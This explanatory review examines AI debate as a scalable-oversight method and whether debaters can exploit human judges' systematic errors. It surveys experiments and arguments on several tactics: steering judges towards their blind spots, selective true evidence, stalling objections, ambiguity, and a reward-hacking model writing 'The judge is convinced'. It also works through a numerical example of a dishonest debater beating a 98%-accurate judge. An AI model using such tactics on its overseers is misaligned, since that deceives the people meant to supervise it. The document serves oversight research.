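# How vulnerable human judges in AI debate are to persuasion tailored to them

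## How AI debate works and what tailoring to a judge means

AI debate is a proposed form of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, often a person who could not have answered it alone, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, introduced the idea. Developers can also use the judge's verdict as a reward during training, which teaches the debaters to argue in whatever way wins. This might make them better at finding and explaining the truth, but it might also make them better at pleasing the judge.

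AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls debate with a judge "judge-mediated" to distinguish it from these methods. Only judge-mediated debate raises the problem of a debater tailoring its arguments to the judge.

### Why people may be unable to check the work

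Much of the training of today's language models depends on people's opinions of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the reward. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Raters in that position can only reward code that looks right. Their prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases also produce systematic errors, which are mistakes a judge makes predictably on a kind of question or argument. Training can pick up the pattern in these errors, whereas random mistakes tend to average out over many ratings.

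Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to imitate. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. Supervision is harder still when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticising in turn. Debate lets two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score.

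They also give a mathematical version, with a fast algorithm H as the judge. Alone, the judge can answer a question q only by computing H(q). With one advocate, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some argument x the judge can check and accept. With two opponents, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x survives every possible reply y. Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can in principle decide every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake, which is not true of human judges.

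### One debate from question to verdict

The procedure itself is short:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that an honest debater defends the correct one and a dishonest debater defends the incorrect one. They can then count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

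In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates of this kind at New York University. Human debaters, many from the university's debate team, stood in for capable AI. They had read a science fiction story that the judge had not read. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified as genuine.

In one of the stories, "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the question was why. Debater A answered that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and Debater B that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being right.

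A opened with a passage in which the police find two Cuban agents with a cache of arms, and the Cubans protest that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which sounded like a statement of motive. The judge's confidence in A fell to 30%. The judge also complained that A had not mentioned arms, but later admitted this was wrong. The judge asked A whether the fat little Russian was really Pashkov. A produced a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat, and the judge moved to 60% but still wanted to know how the framing worked. A then quoted a passage in which Pashkov drops an invoice he had taken from the Cubans onto the seat of a stolen car. Asked for more of the sale scene, B quoted a passage in which Pashkov pockets the same invoice, which helped A. The judge finished at 99% for A, who was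 right, and noted that B had never contested A's evidence.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent and the judge can question only that AI. The consultant usually has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, which Michael and colleagues intend as a worst case of RLHF. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds "open" versions, where the consultant or one of the debaters picks its own side. Michael and colleagues also ran "The Cool War" as a consultancy, with a human consultant defending B's answer. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other side, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called it a tough sell, and left out the planted invoice. After many more questions the judge voted 60% for the wrong answer, suspecting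 that evidence "could be being hidden". Michael and colleagues picked this pair of transcripts for its vivid contrast, so it illustrates the two formats but doesn't show how often either one works.

### From verdict to reward

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by log₂(p), where p is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. In the debate about Pashkov, A scored log₂(0.99), about −0.01, and B scored log₂(0.01), about −6.6. These scores determined the students' places on a leaderboard, and a similar score can serve as an AI system's reward. Irving and colleagues use a simpler zero-sum rule in which one side's win is the other side's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the human as approving one of the answers, "thereby allocating reward" to the system that gave it.

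Training repeats this over many questions. One model plays both sides, the judge picks a winner, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the winning side's moves become more likely and the losing side's less likely. Because the model plays against itself, its opponent improves as it does. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

During training, the truth affects a debater's reward only through the judge's verdict. A debater who raises the judge's confidence in its answer from 60% to 99% gets the same reward whether it used a decisive quotation or flattery. Many experiments don't train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, had existing models debate before other models and left the use of verdicts as rewards to future work. Such experiments can measure whether a judge is open to a tactic, but not whether debaters would discover that tactic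 through training.

### One judge or many

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues did not expect people to judge every debate. They suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post announcing the proposal, says that judges should eventually be people or models trained on relatively few human judgements. Michael and colleagues outline a similar arrangement in which people keep correcting the AI judge as the debaters improve.

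The number of judges matters for tailoring. If one person decides the debates, the debaters have to satisfy that person's quirks, among other things, whereas each person's quirks count for little if a model learns from the pooled verdicts of many people. Suppose rater i's error on some kind of argument is b + eᵢ, where b is shared by everyone and eᵢ is specific to that rater. The average error of n raters is then b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. With a hundred raters, each eᵢ has a hundredth of the weight it would have if that rater judged alone, and individual errors in opposite directions cancel. The shared error b stays the same size no matter how many raters there are.

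So pooling verdicts makes tailoring to one person less effective but does not protect against tricks that work on nearly everybody. It also introduces a new kind of error, because the AI judge will imitate people imperfectly and debaters may find arguments that sway it but would sway no human. The protection weakens if a few specialists supply most of the verdicts, or if the AI judge receives information about whose verdict it should predict.

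### Levels of tailoring

Tailoring means shaping an argument to what the debater knows or can infer about the judge. How much the debater needs to know varies.

General manipulation exploits weaknesses that most people share, so it requires familiarity with people but no information about the individual judge. For example, AISI notes that non-experts may judge an expert's trustworthiness by surface features such as tone and confidence, so a debater can use a crisp, confident tone with any judge.

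Tailoring to a group means using something that many judges share but others do not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Both groups of human judges saw the same kind of debate, but a debater who knew a judge's group could have chosen different evidence for each.

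A debater tailoring arguments to an individual uses what is particular to that judge. For example, the judge in the Pashkov consultancy grew impatient with loose paraphrase and demanded quotations highlighted in yellow, which marked certified text. A consultant who noticed this could fill every turn with highlighted quotations, even irrelevant ones.

The levels overlap in practice. Most people share belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, but to exploit it, a debater has to know what the particular judge believes.

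### How a model could come to know its judge

The simplest way to let debaters tailor their arguments is to give them a profile of the judge. Rahman and colleagues did this in one condition of a second experiment, where the judges were language models playing people of a given age, politics and set of COVID-19 beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) worked out which side each of four models favoured on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then told the model that its judge leaned the other way. The models often chose to argue the judge's side instead of their own, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Two of the models switched more often in debate and the other two in consultancy, where a model argues alone, so facing an opponent did not reliably prevent switching. The judge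 was another language model instructed to stay objective, so the experiment shows that models will tailor their arguments, but not whether tailoring makes those arguments more persuasive.

A debater can also learn from the judge during the debate. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge writes comments and gives a probability after each round, and the debaters see both. Debater A could see the judge's probability go from 30% to 60%, for example, and knew which quotation had come in between. There is good reason to allow this, because in pilot debates without questions from the judge, simple confusions sometimes went uncorrected. But the participants also concluded that it helps a dishonest consultant to act compliant when a judge becomes suspicious, and they advised judges not to believe a debater merely because it engages with them.

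A debater can also use a judge's published writing to tailor its arguments. Articles, reviews and court opinions show which arguments their author finds convincing, and a language model may have been trained on them. Lawyers read a court judge's past opinions for the same purpose.

Finally, a debater could use a judge's past verdicts to tailor its arguments. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that carry information over from past debates, and argued that this does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game, because a strategy that treats each debate separately does at least as well. Their argument applies only to debaters who already play optimally, and even then the best play in a single debate depends on who is judging. A model also doesn't need an explicit record of verdicts, because training can build a person's preferences into it if that person's verdicts supply the reward for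 thousands of debates.

### When tailoring helps and when it harms

Some tailoring is just good explanation. Michael and colleagues point out that when people put their own questions to a debate system, the right answer may depend on their situation and values, so the debaters need to know something about them. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one agent recommends Bali for a holiday and the other objects that "your passport won't arrive in time". The objection may apply only to this judge, who needs to hear it. But Michael and colleagues also warn that debaters might talk a judge into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

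A debater who knows what a judge believes can use that knowledge to help the judge understand a true point or to mislead them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies and recorded their beliefs beforehand. They explain that someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than the truth, which is that it restricted an existing market. The debaters in the experiment never learned what the judge believed. If they had, an honest debater could have shown that such aircraft flew, a step another judge would not need, before explaining the policy. A dishonest debater could have described the policy as research into a machine nobody had built and left the mistaken belief unmentioned, so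 that nothing prompted the judge to question it. This tactic would work just as well if the belief were true, or if it were some other false belief, because it depends on what the judge thinks and not on what happened.

The two can be separated by testing whether the judge is less accurate when the debaters know something about the judge than in otherwise identical debates where they do not. A debater's win rate is not enough, because the judge's accuracy rises when the honest debater wins more often. Rahman and colleagues ran this comparison with language-model judges and found no fall in accuracy. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. However, both debaters had the same profile, neither had been trained on that judge's verdicts, and the judge was a model playing a role, so the result is weak evidence about a person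 facing debaters who have learned that person's habits. The test also needs questions with known answers, which rules out the moral dilemmas used in the 2025 experiment.

Researchers disagree about what to expect when the judge is human and the debaters have trained to win. One view is that training rewards whatever wins the judge's approval, so capable debaters will find and exploit judges' weaknesses. Another is that the opposing debater protects the judge, since it gains by exposing a misleading appeal. A third is that judges will keep making mistakes whatever anyone does, so researchers should design protocols that give good results despite those mistakes.

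## The case that debaters will exploit human judges

The pessimistic view of debate starts from the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal relies on an agent whose incentives differ from its own and whose work it can't fully check, so the agent may do whatever passes inspection. In a 2026 talk at the University of Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the AISI cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris argued that capable AI makes this problem particularly hard. He presented debate as a promising response, but one that is vulnerable if the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots".

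Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made the same case in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in training without doing the intended task any better. Here the flaw that the model exploits is the judge's systematic error. The argument has four steps:

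1. Human judges make systematic errors.
2. Debaters choose which arguments and sub-questions the judge considers.
3. Training rewards whatever wins the verdict.
4. Trained debaters will therefore steer debates towards the judge's errors.

Experiments have found that judges make systematic errors and that some dishonest debaters won by directing a judge's attention. Debate training rewards winning by design. The claim that debaters will exploit human judges is still a prediction, because there appears to be no published experiment in which two AI debaters trained on a particular person's verdicts.

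### Early versions of the worry

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original 2018 debate proposal, and Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Debate could remove a judge's bias if the judge is willing to adjust once someone points it out. But a judge with strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, might accept misleading sources and then refuse to hear what was wrong with them. The best possible debater before that judge "might be quite malicious", winning with convincing but wrong arguments.

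They inferred that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this only an intuition, and proposed testing it with people as the debaters, without waiting for better AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the threshold idea. One experiment with AI judges suggests that the relationship between judges' ability and debate's success may be less simple. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges that could check a few facts failed up to 7.5 percentage points more often than judges that could check none.

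A judge who is right nearly all the time would presumably clear any reasonable threshold. But under the 2026 argument, a debater might still mislead that judge by finding the few questions the judge gets wrong.

### Errors that a debater could predict

Psychologists have documented many systematic biases in how people choose. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list several in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal. For example, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and an arbitrary starting number can pull their estimates towards it. They argue that the same biases contaminate the human feedback used to train AI, but add that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text. So although the biases are well established, their size in a debate is much less certain.

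Michael and colleagues provide some direct evidence from an experiment with human debaters. They labelled the causes of the judges' wrong verdicts, sometimes giving one verdict several labels. In 38% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's, and in 13% the judge had relied on superficial features of how the debaters behaved. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from only about two dozen mistakes. But the dishonest debaters won these debates without any training on the judge's past verdicts.

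Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to set out a full argument that an AI system trained by debate would be safe. They worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. Their system would do AI research, where they think moral and emotional biases are probably less common in people's judgements, but they still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning.

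### Choosing what the judge decides

Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss recursive debate, in which the debaters split a question into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can rule on. For example, the question might be whether a clinical trial shows a drug works. One debater says it does, because the two groups of patients were comparable and the patients who dropped out did not distort the result. The opponent disputes the claim about dropouts, so the debate narrows to that claim, which the first debater breaks down in turn. Eventually they may be arguing over whether a table lists 12 dropouts or 21, which the judge can look up.

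Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on AISI's work, describes the process as a tree with human judgements at the leaves. A single debate follows one path down the tree, which the debaters choose. If the judgement at the end of that path settles the whole debate, an error in it makes the final answer wrong.

Debaters can also steer judges without recursion. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about common misconceptions in which their strongest AI judge had picked the wrong answer. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater got the judge to accept a reading that suited its answer. In another two, it encouraged an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. AISI cites early trials at OpenAI in which malicious human debaters could also win with human judges, by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws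 were hard to find.

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey showed in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters can mislead a judge by choosing which evidence to present, even if every statement is true. In their simplified model, the world is a long list of features, and debaters truthfully reveal one per turn. The judge updates correctly on each feature but will hear only a fixed number, and treats them as if nobody had selected them to persuade.

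Suppose a claim is true only if eight conditions all hold, and the judge gives each condition a 50% chance. All eight hold, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater reveals five of the conditions, while the dishonest one fills its turns with irrelevant facts. The judge now thinks three conditions remain in doubt and gives the true claim a probability of (1/2)³, or 12.5%. A shrewder judge would wonder why the dishonest debater had never produced a condition that failed. The judge in the Pashkov debate did something like this when noting that B had not contested A's evidence.

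A dishonest debater can also stall by raising objections that seem decisive but have answers. The honest debater has to use at least one turn to answer each objection, so with enough of them the debate ends before all are answered. Kovařík and Carey constructed these examples as worst cases, but remark that such failures might become the norm with a biased judge.

### How a 2% error rate can lose most debates

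In an example with invented numbers, an honest debater defends a correct answer with an argument of 100 small claims, all true. The dishonest debater can dispute any one of them, and the judge's ruling on that claim decides the debate. The judge is wrong about 2% of such claims, and the errors are independent.

The chance that the judge would get at least one of the 100 claims wrong is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the dishonest debater can always find such a claim when one exists, and nothing the honest debater adds changes the ruling, the wrong answer wins 87% of these debates. Yet a researcher who tested the judge on randomly chosen claims would measure 98% accuracy. Halving the judge's error rate to 1% only lowers the dishonest debater's win rate to 63%, and an error rate of 0.1% still leaves it at about 10%.

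A judge's average accuracy on randomly drawn questions may overstate their accuracy in debate, because debaters can look for questions the judge gets wrong. Irving distinguishes between a natural distribution of questions, such as those people normally get asked, and the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. A judge could be wrong on only a small fraction ε of the natural questions while the debaters concentrate on exactly that fraction. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters bring, but to measure accuracy on them they also need the right answers, which are hard to get in the cases scalable oversight is meant for. In the discussion below the post, a reader asks how anyone could establish ε by experiment without those answers. One suggestion is to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions.

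The 87% depends heavily on the debater being able to predict the judge's errors and on those errors being independent of one another. If the errors were random, so that the same claim might get the right ruling today and the wrong one tomorrow, the debater could not know in advance which claim to pick and would win 2% of the time. If the judge instead had one false belief that spoiled every answer on 2% of topics and no answers on any others, the debater would win only the debates on those topics, which is also 2% if topics come up at random. Real errors probably fall between full independence and this extreme, since one misconception usually affects several related questions but not all of them.

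This makes it hard to say how accurate a judge needs to be. Buhl and colleagues list what level of systematic error is "low enough" as an open problem, and the arithmetic suggests that the level depends on how many questions a debater can reach. It also limits what ordinary experiments can prove. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the experimenters assigned the debaters fixed statements to argue for. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern the average case, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the worst case crucial, meaning the worst of all the claims a hostile debater could put to the judge.

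### What knowing the judge adds

In the illustration, the debater knows exactly which claims the judge would get wrong. A debater who knows nothing about the judge would have to choose a claim at random and would win 2% of the time. Partial knowledge gives a win rate between these two. Suppose ten of the 100 claims are about statistics, and this judge gets 15% of those wrong but only about 0.6% of the rest, so the overall error rate is still 2%. A debater who has learned that this judge is weak on statistics can dispute any of the ten and win 15% of the time, over seven times as often as by choosing at random.

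If most people were weak on statistics, a debater could exploit that without tailoring its arguments to the judge. But AISI lists "idiosyncratic priors" as a source of systematic error, and a debater can find those only by learning about the judge or the judge's group. Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 but by only 4.7% among sceptical judges. A debater who knew only a judge's group would therefore have some idea of how easily debate would lead that judge to the correct answer.

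The honest debater can also use knowledge of the judge, for example by looking for an argument that doesn't depend on statistical claims if the judge struggles with them. This knowledge gives the dishonest debater an advantage only if the honest debater can't avoid claims the judge evaluates poorly, or if misleading the judge about those claims is easier than explaining them.

### Whether training would find the errors

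Debaters can exploit a judge without having anything like a wish to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. In their example, it could learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because that makes them sound more convincing.

Models learn to exploit AI judges, at least when they argue without an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one training run in which such a model began inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Few people would fall for so crude a trick. Finding a person's weaknesses would require more trial and error, and each trial would take some of that person's time.

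Debaters might not need much human judging to learn a judge's errors, however. If the errors are stable and fall into 100 recognisable kinds, a debater could try to exploit each kind twice in 200 debates. At half an hour per debate, that is 100 hours of judging, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. In practice the kinds would be less distinct, and a debater might lose for many unrelated reasons, so learning would probably be slower. But if the judge is an AI trained to imitate people, debaters can face it any number of times. If it has learned people's systematic errors along with their good judgement, the debaters could discover those errors without using any more human time. Voudouris suggests juries as a partial remedy, though they help less when the jurors share the same errors.

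### The opponent may contest the steering

The main reply is that the honest debater also shapes the debate, and it gains by pointing out when the dishonest debater steers towards one of the judge's weak spots. It could object that the disputed point doesn't decide the question, or offer an easier way to check it. Irving and Askell explicitly count pointing out a bias that might mislead the judge as a legitimate argument. The 87% in the illustration doesn't account for these responses, because it was calculated on the assumption that the judge's ruling on a claim stays the same whatever the honest debater says.

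Some evidence favours the reply. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes experiments in which AI agents argued about images before an AI judge. When the judge did not adapt, accuracy under consultancy fell as the agents became more capable, while accuracy under debate held steady. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that when human judges reached wrong verdicts in debates, it was usually because the debater defending the correct answer had argued poorly. Often that debater didn't use a quotation from the story that would have settled the matter. More capable debaters should make fewer such mistakes, although Michael and colleagues caution that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

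But an objection helps only if the judge can use it. Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles and traced 11 of them to logical errors by the AI judge. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still ruled for the opponent. A human judge with a firm false belief might do the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes "obfuscated" arguments, where the opposing debater can only guess which step is false and so has nothing specific to show the judge.

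## The case that an opposing debater protects the judge

The optimistic view of debate depends on a claim central to the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Later writers often change "lie" to "lie convincingly", which is presumably what was meant, since anyone can make a false statement. If the claim holds, a debater who exploits a judge's weakness gives its opponent an easy way to win, and debaters trained to win should learn not to exploit it. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds is an empirical question, to be answered separately for each setting.

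### Why a lie can be easier to refute than to defend

One of their examples is the question of how many primes there are up to 1,024. The answer is 172, but the judge has no time to count them and can only do simple sums and test whether one number is prime.

A dishonest debater answers 173 and then has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 97 for the numbers up to 512 and 75 for the rest, so if the debater's two counts add up to 173, at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the dishonest debater has to split that half the same way. After ten splits, the false count covers a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

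The dishonest debater can't avoid being caught, because each time the range is split, it has to lie again about a smaller range. A profile of the judge wouldn't help either side, since the judge only does arithmetic. Arguments in ordinary language rarely divide so cleanly. They may depend on what a word means or how much weight a fact deserves, and the judge's own opinions matter to those questions.

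### The opponent's motive

Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being right, and debater A raises its answer to 70% by appealing to the judge's fear of a drug's side effects. Debater B's answer falls to 30%, and B can regain the lost 20 points by showing that the fear is misplaced. In consultancy, where only one AI argues, the same appeal hurts no opponent, so nobody has a reason to point it out.

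Irving and colleagues hoped that training would reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. They expected that, if their central claim was true, both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could and look for details the other had missed. They also saw that training might be unstable, because debaters could become honest, forget how to answer the dishonest arguments they no longer met, and then lose to a debater that started lying again.

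However, under a zero-sum reward, B gains from anything that lowers A's chances, including manipulating the judge. B could answer an appeal to fear with a stronger appeal to hope. When both debaters are copies of one model, a trick that works equally well for either answer, such as flattery, should give neither side an advantage on average. But a judge's existing belief usually favours one answer, so only one debater can appeal to it. If the belief is false, the honest debater has to change the judge's mind. Knowledge of the judge should therefore matter most when the judge already leans towards the wrong answer.

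### What the judge has to contribute

Exposing a manipulation helps only if the judge accepts the objection. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to different AI judges, each instructed to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% afterwards with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have had trouble following instructions both to hold a belief and to revise it for good reasons, so these figures are a poor guide to how people would respond. But they show that an opponent's arguments can correct one judge and fail with another.

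The judge also has to wait for the reply. In the holiday example, a judge who stops after hearing that the passport won't arrive in time will reject Bali without hearing that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could decide when to stop, and some stopped early. In 25% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped before anyone could respond to the new reasoning.

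### Early experiments with human judges

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 using hard questions about long stories. According to Michael and colleagues, the debates lasted one or two turns, with at most one refutation, and the judge could look through the story for 90 seconds. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment.

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null results: the debaters never had to defend their arguments against sustained criticism, the judges could not question the debaters, and a judge might learn more from skimming the story than from the debaters' excerpts. The results are therefore weak evidence against the 2018 claim, which concerns debates where an opponent can keep replying. They do show that presenting two opposing arguments is not enough to help a judge.

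In their own experiment the following year, Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge and let debates continue until the judge was satisfied. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

The consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters combined, 402 characters against 362. Yet judges learned about nine times as much per round from debates, which the experimenters measured by how far the judge's probability moved towards the right answer. Michael and colleagues think this is because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less direct evidence. No opponent tests a consultant's claims, and dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

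When the experimenters replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 was so bad at lying that judges did better when the consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose. The comparison between people and AI is also rough, because the experimenters added consultancy and AI debaters partway through and the participants changed over time.

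*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported a clear benefit from debate between AIs. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, again with stories the judge could not read and software that verified quotations. They recruited 30 people, kept the 21 whose verdicts and explanations were most reliable, and collected 953 judgements on 47 questions. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but on a different batch of questions.

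### Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

One fear about debate is that more persuasive debaters might make judges less accurate, because a dishonest debater has little to rely on except persuasion, while an honest one also has the facts. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges.

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In one method, the debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. This second model had not read the story and was not told which answer was correct. Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by varying the debater model and the amount of selection, then ran a tournament between them.

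They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a difference in ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers, C, and another for defending incorrect answers, I. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the formula gives the chance that the correct side wins as:

1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If better persuasion raised both ratings by 100 points, accuracy would not change. If it widened the gap from 50 points to 150, accuracy would rise from 57% to 70%.

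In the tournament, more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. When debaters then argued against copies of themselves on new questions, the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and the trend held with two other AI judges. In consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate results are good evidence against the simple fear that more persuasive models make judges less accurate.

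Evidence in the story probably explains much of this. More persuasive debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, and a story usually contains better quotations for the correct answer. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because a dishonest debater could lie more easily. They warn that without verified evidence, such a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. The benefit of persuasion may therefore be smaller on questions where the judge can't check any evidence.

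The support from human judges is more limited. In a separate test with 519 judgements, people were less accurate when weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, debated. But those models may also have been worse at understanding the stories and finding quotations, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness. People also responded similarly to the two models even though AI judges had rated them very differently, which suggests that people and AI judges find different things persuasive.

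One comparison comes close to tailoring, though only for an AI judge. In the main runs, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates, so the selection favoured arguments that suited this judge. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the drafts, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were less accurate. Adapting arguments to the judge apparently helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. But GPT-4-Base may simply have been worse at selecting arguments, since the order of the answers strongly biased it. Khan and colleagues never used their human judges' verdicts to select drafts.

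### Judges who already hold a belief

When a debate is about a fictional story, the judge has few existing beliefs for a debater to exploit. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran on such stories, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Two later experiments used subjects on which judges already had opinions.

Rahman and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as the debaters and consultants. Their sceptical judges believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Mainstream beliefs could also lead to wrong answers. For example, a person who trusts masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before to 70.1% after across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

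Debate helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical ones. Debate's lead over consultancy differed much more, at 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. A debater who knew a judge's group could therefore have inferred little about how much debate would help that judge.

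An opposing debater can keep mainstream judges from being talked out of correct answers. When a lone consultant argued for a false answer to a mainstream judge who started out right, the judge ended up wrong about 60% of the time. Over all sessions, including those with honest consultants, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Debate was less effective at correcting firm mistakes. Among judges who began wrong and highly confident, only a third ended up right after a debate, compared with 41.9% after a consultancy, though that difference could be due to chance.

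Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about manipulation. The experimenters chose the 51 debate judges, for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, so the debate judges may have been better than the full group. The debaters also mostly argued about conflicting evidence. Two AI models that classified the transcripts detected few attempts to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to psychological needs, so opponents rarely had such tactics to expose.

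In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. They asked people recruited online whether a development existed, and then which of two more specific statements was true. One group of 92 read a debate about those statements between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. Another group of 80 questioned a single consultant. Everyone then chose between the statements again.

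After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. (Combining the verdicts of several judges raised accuracy further.)

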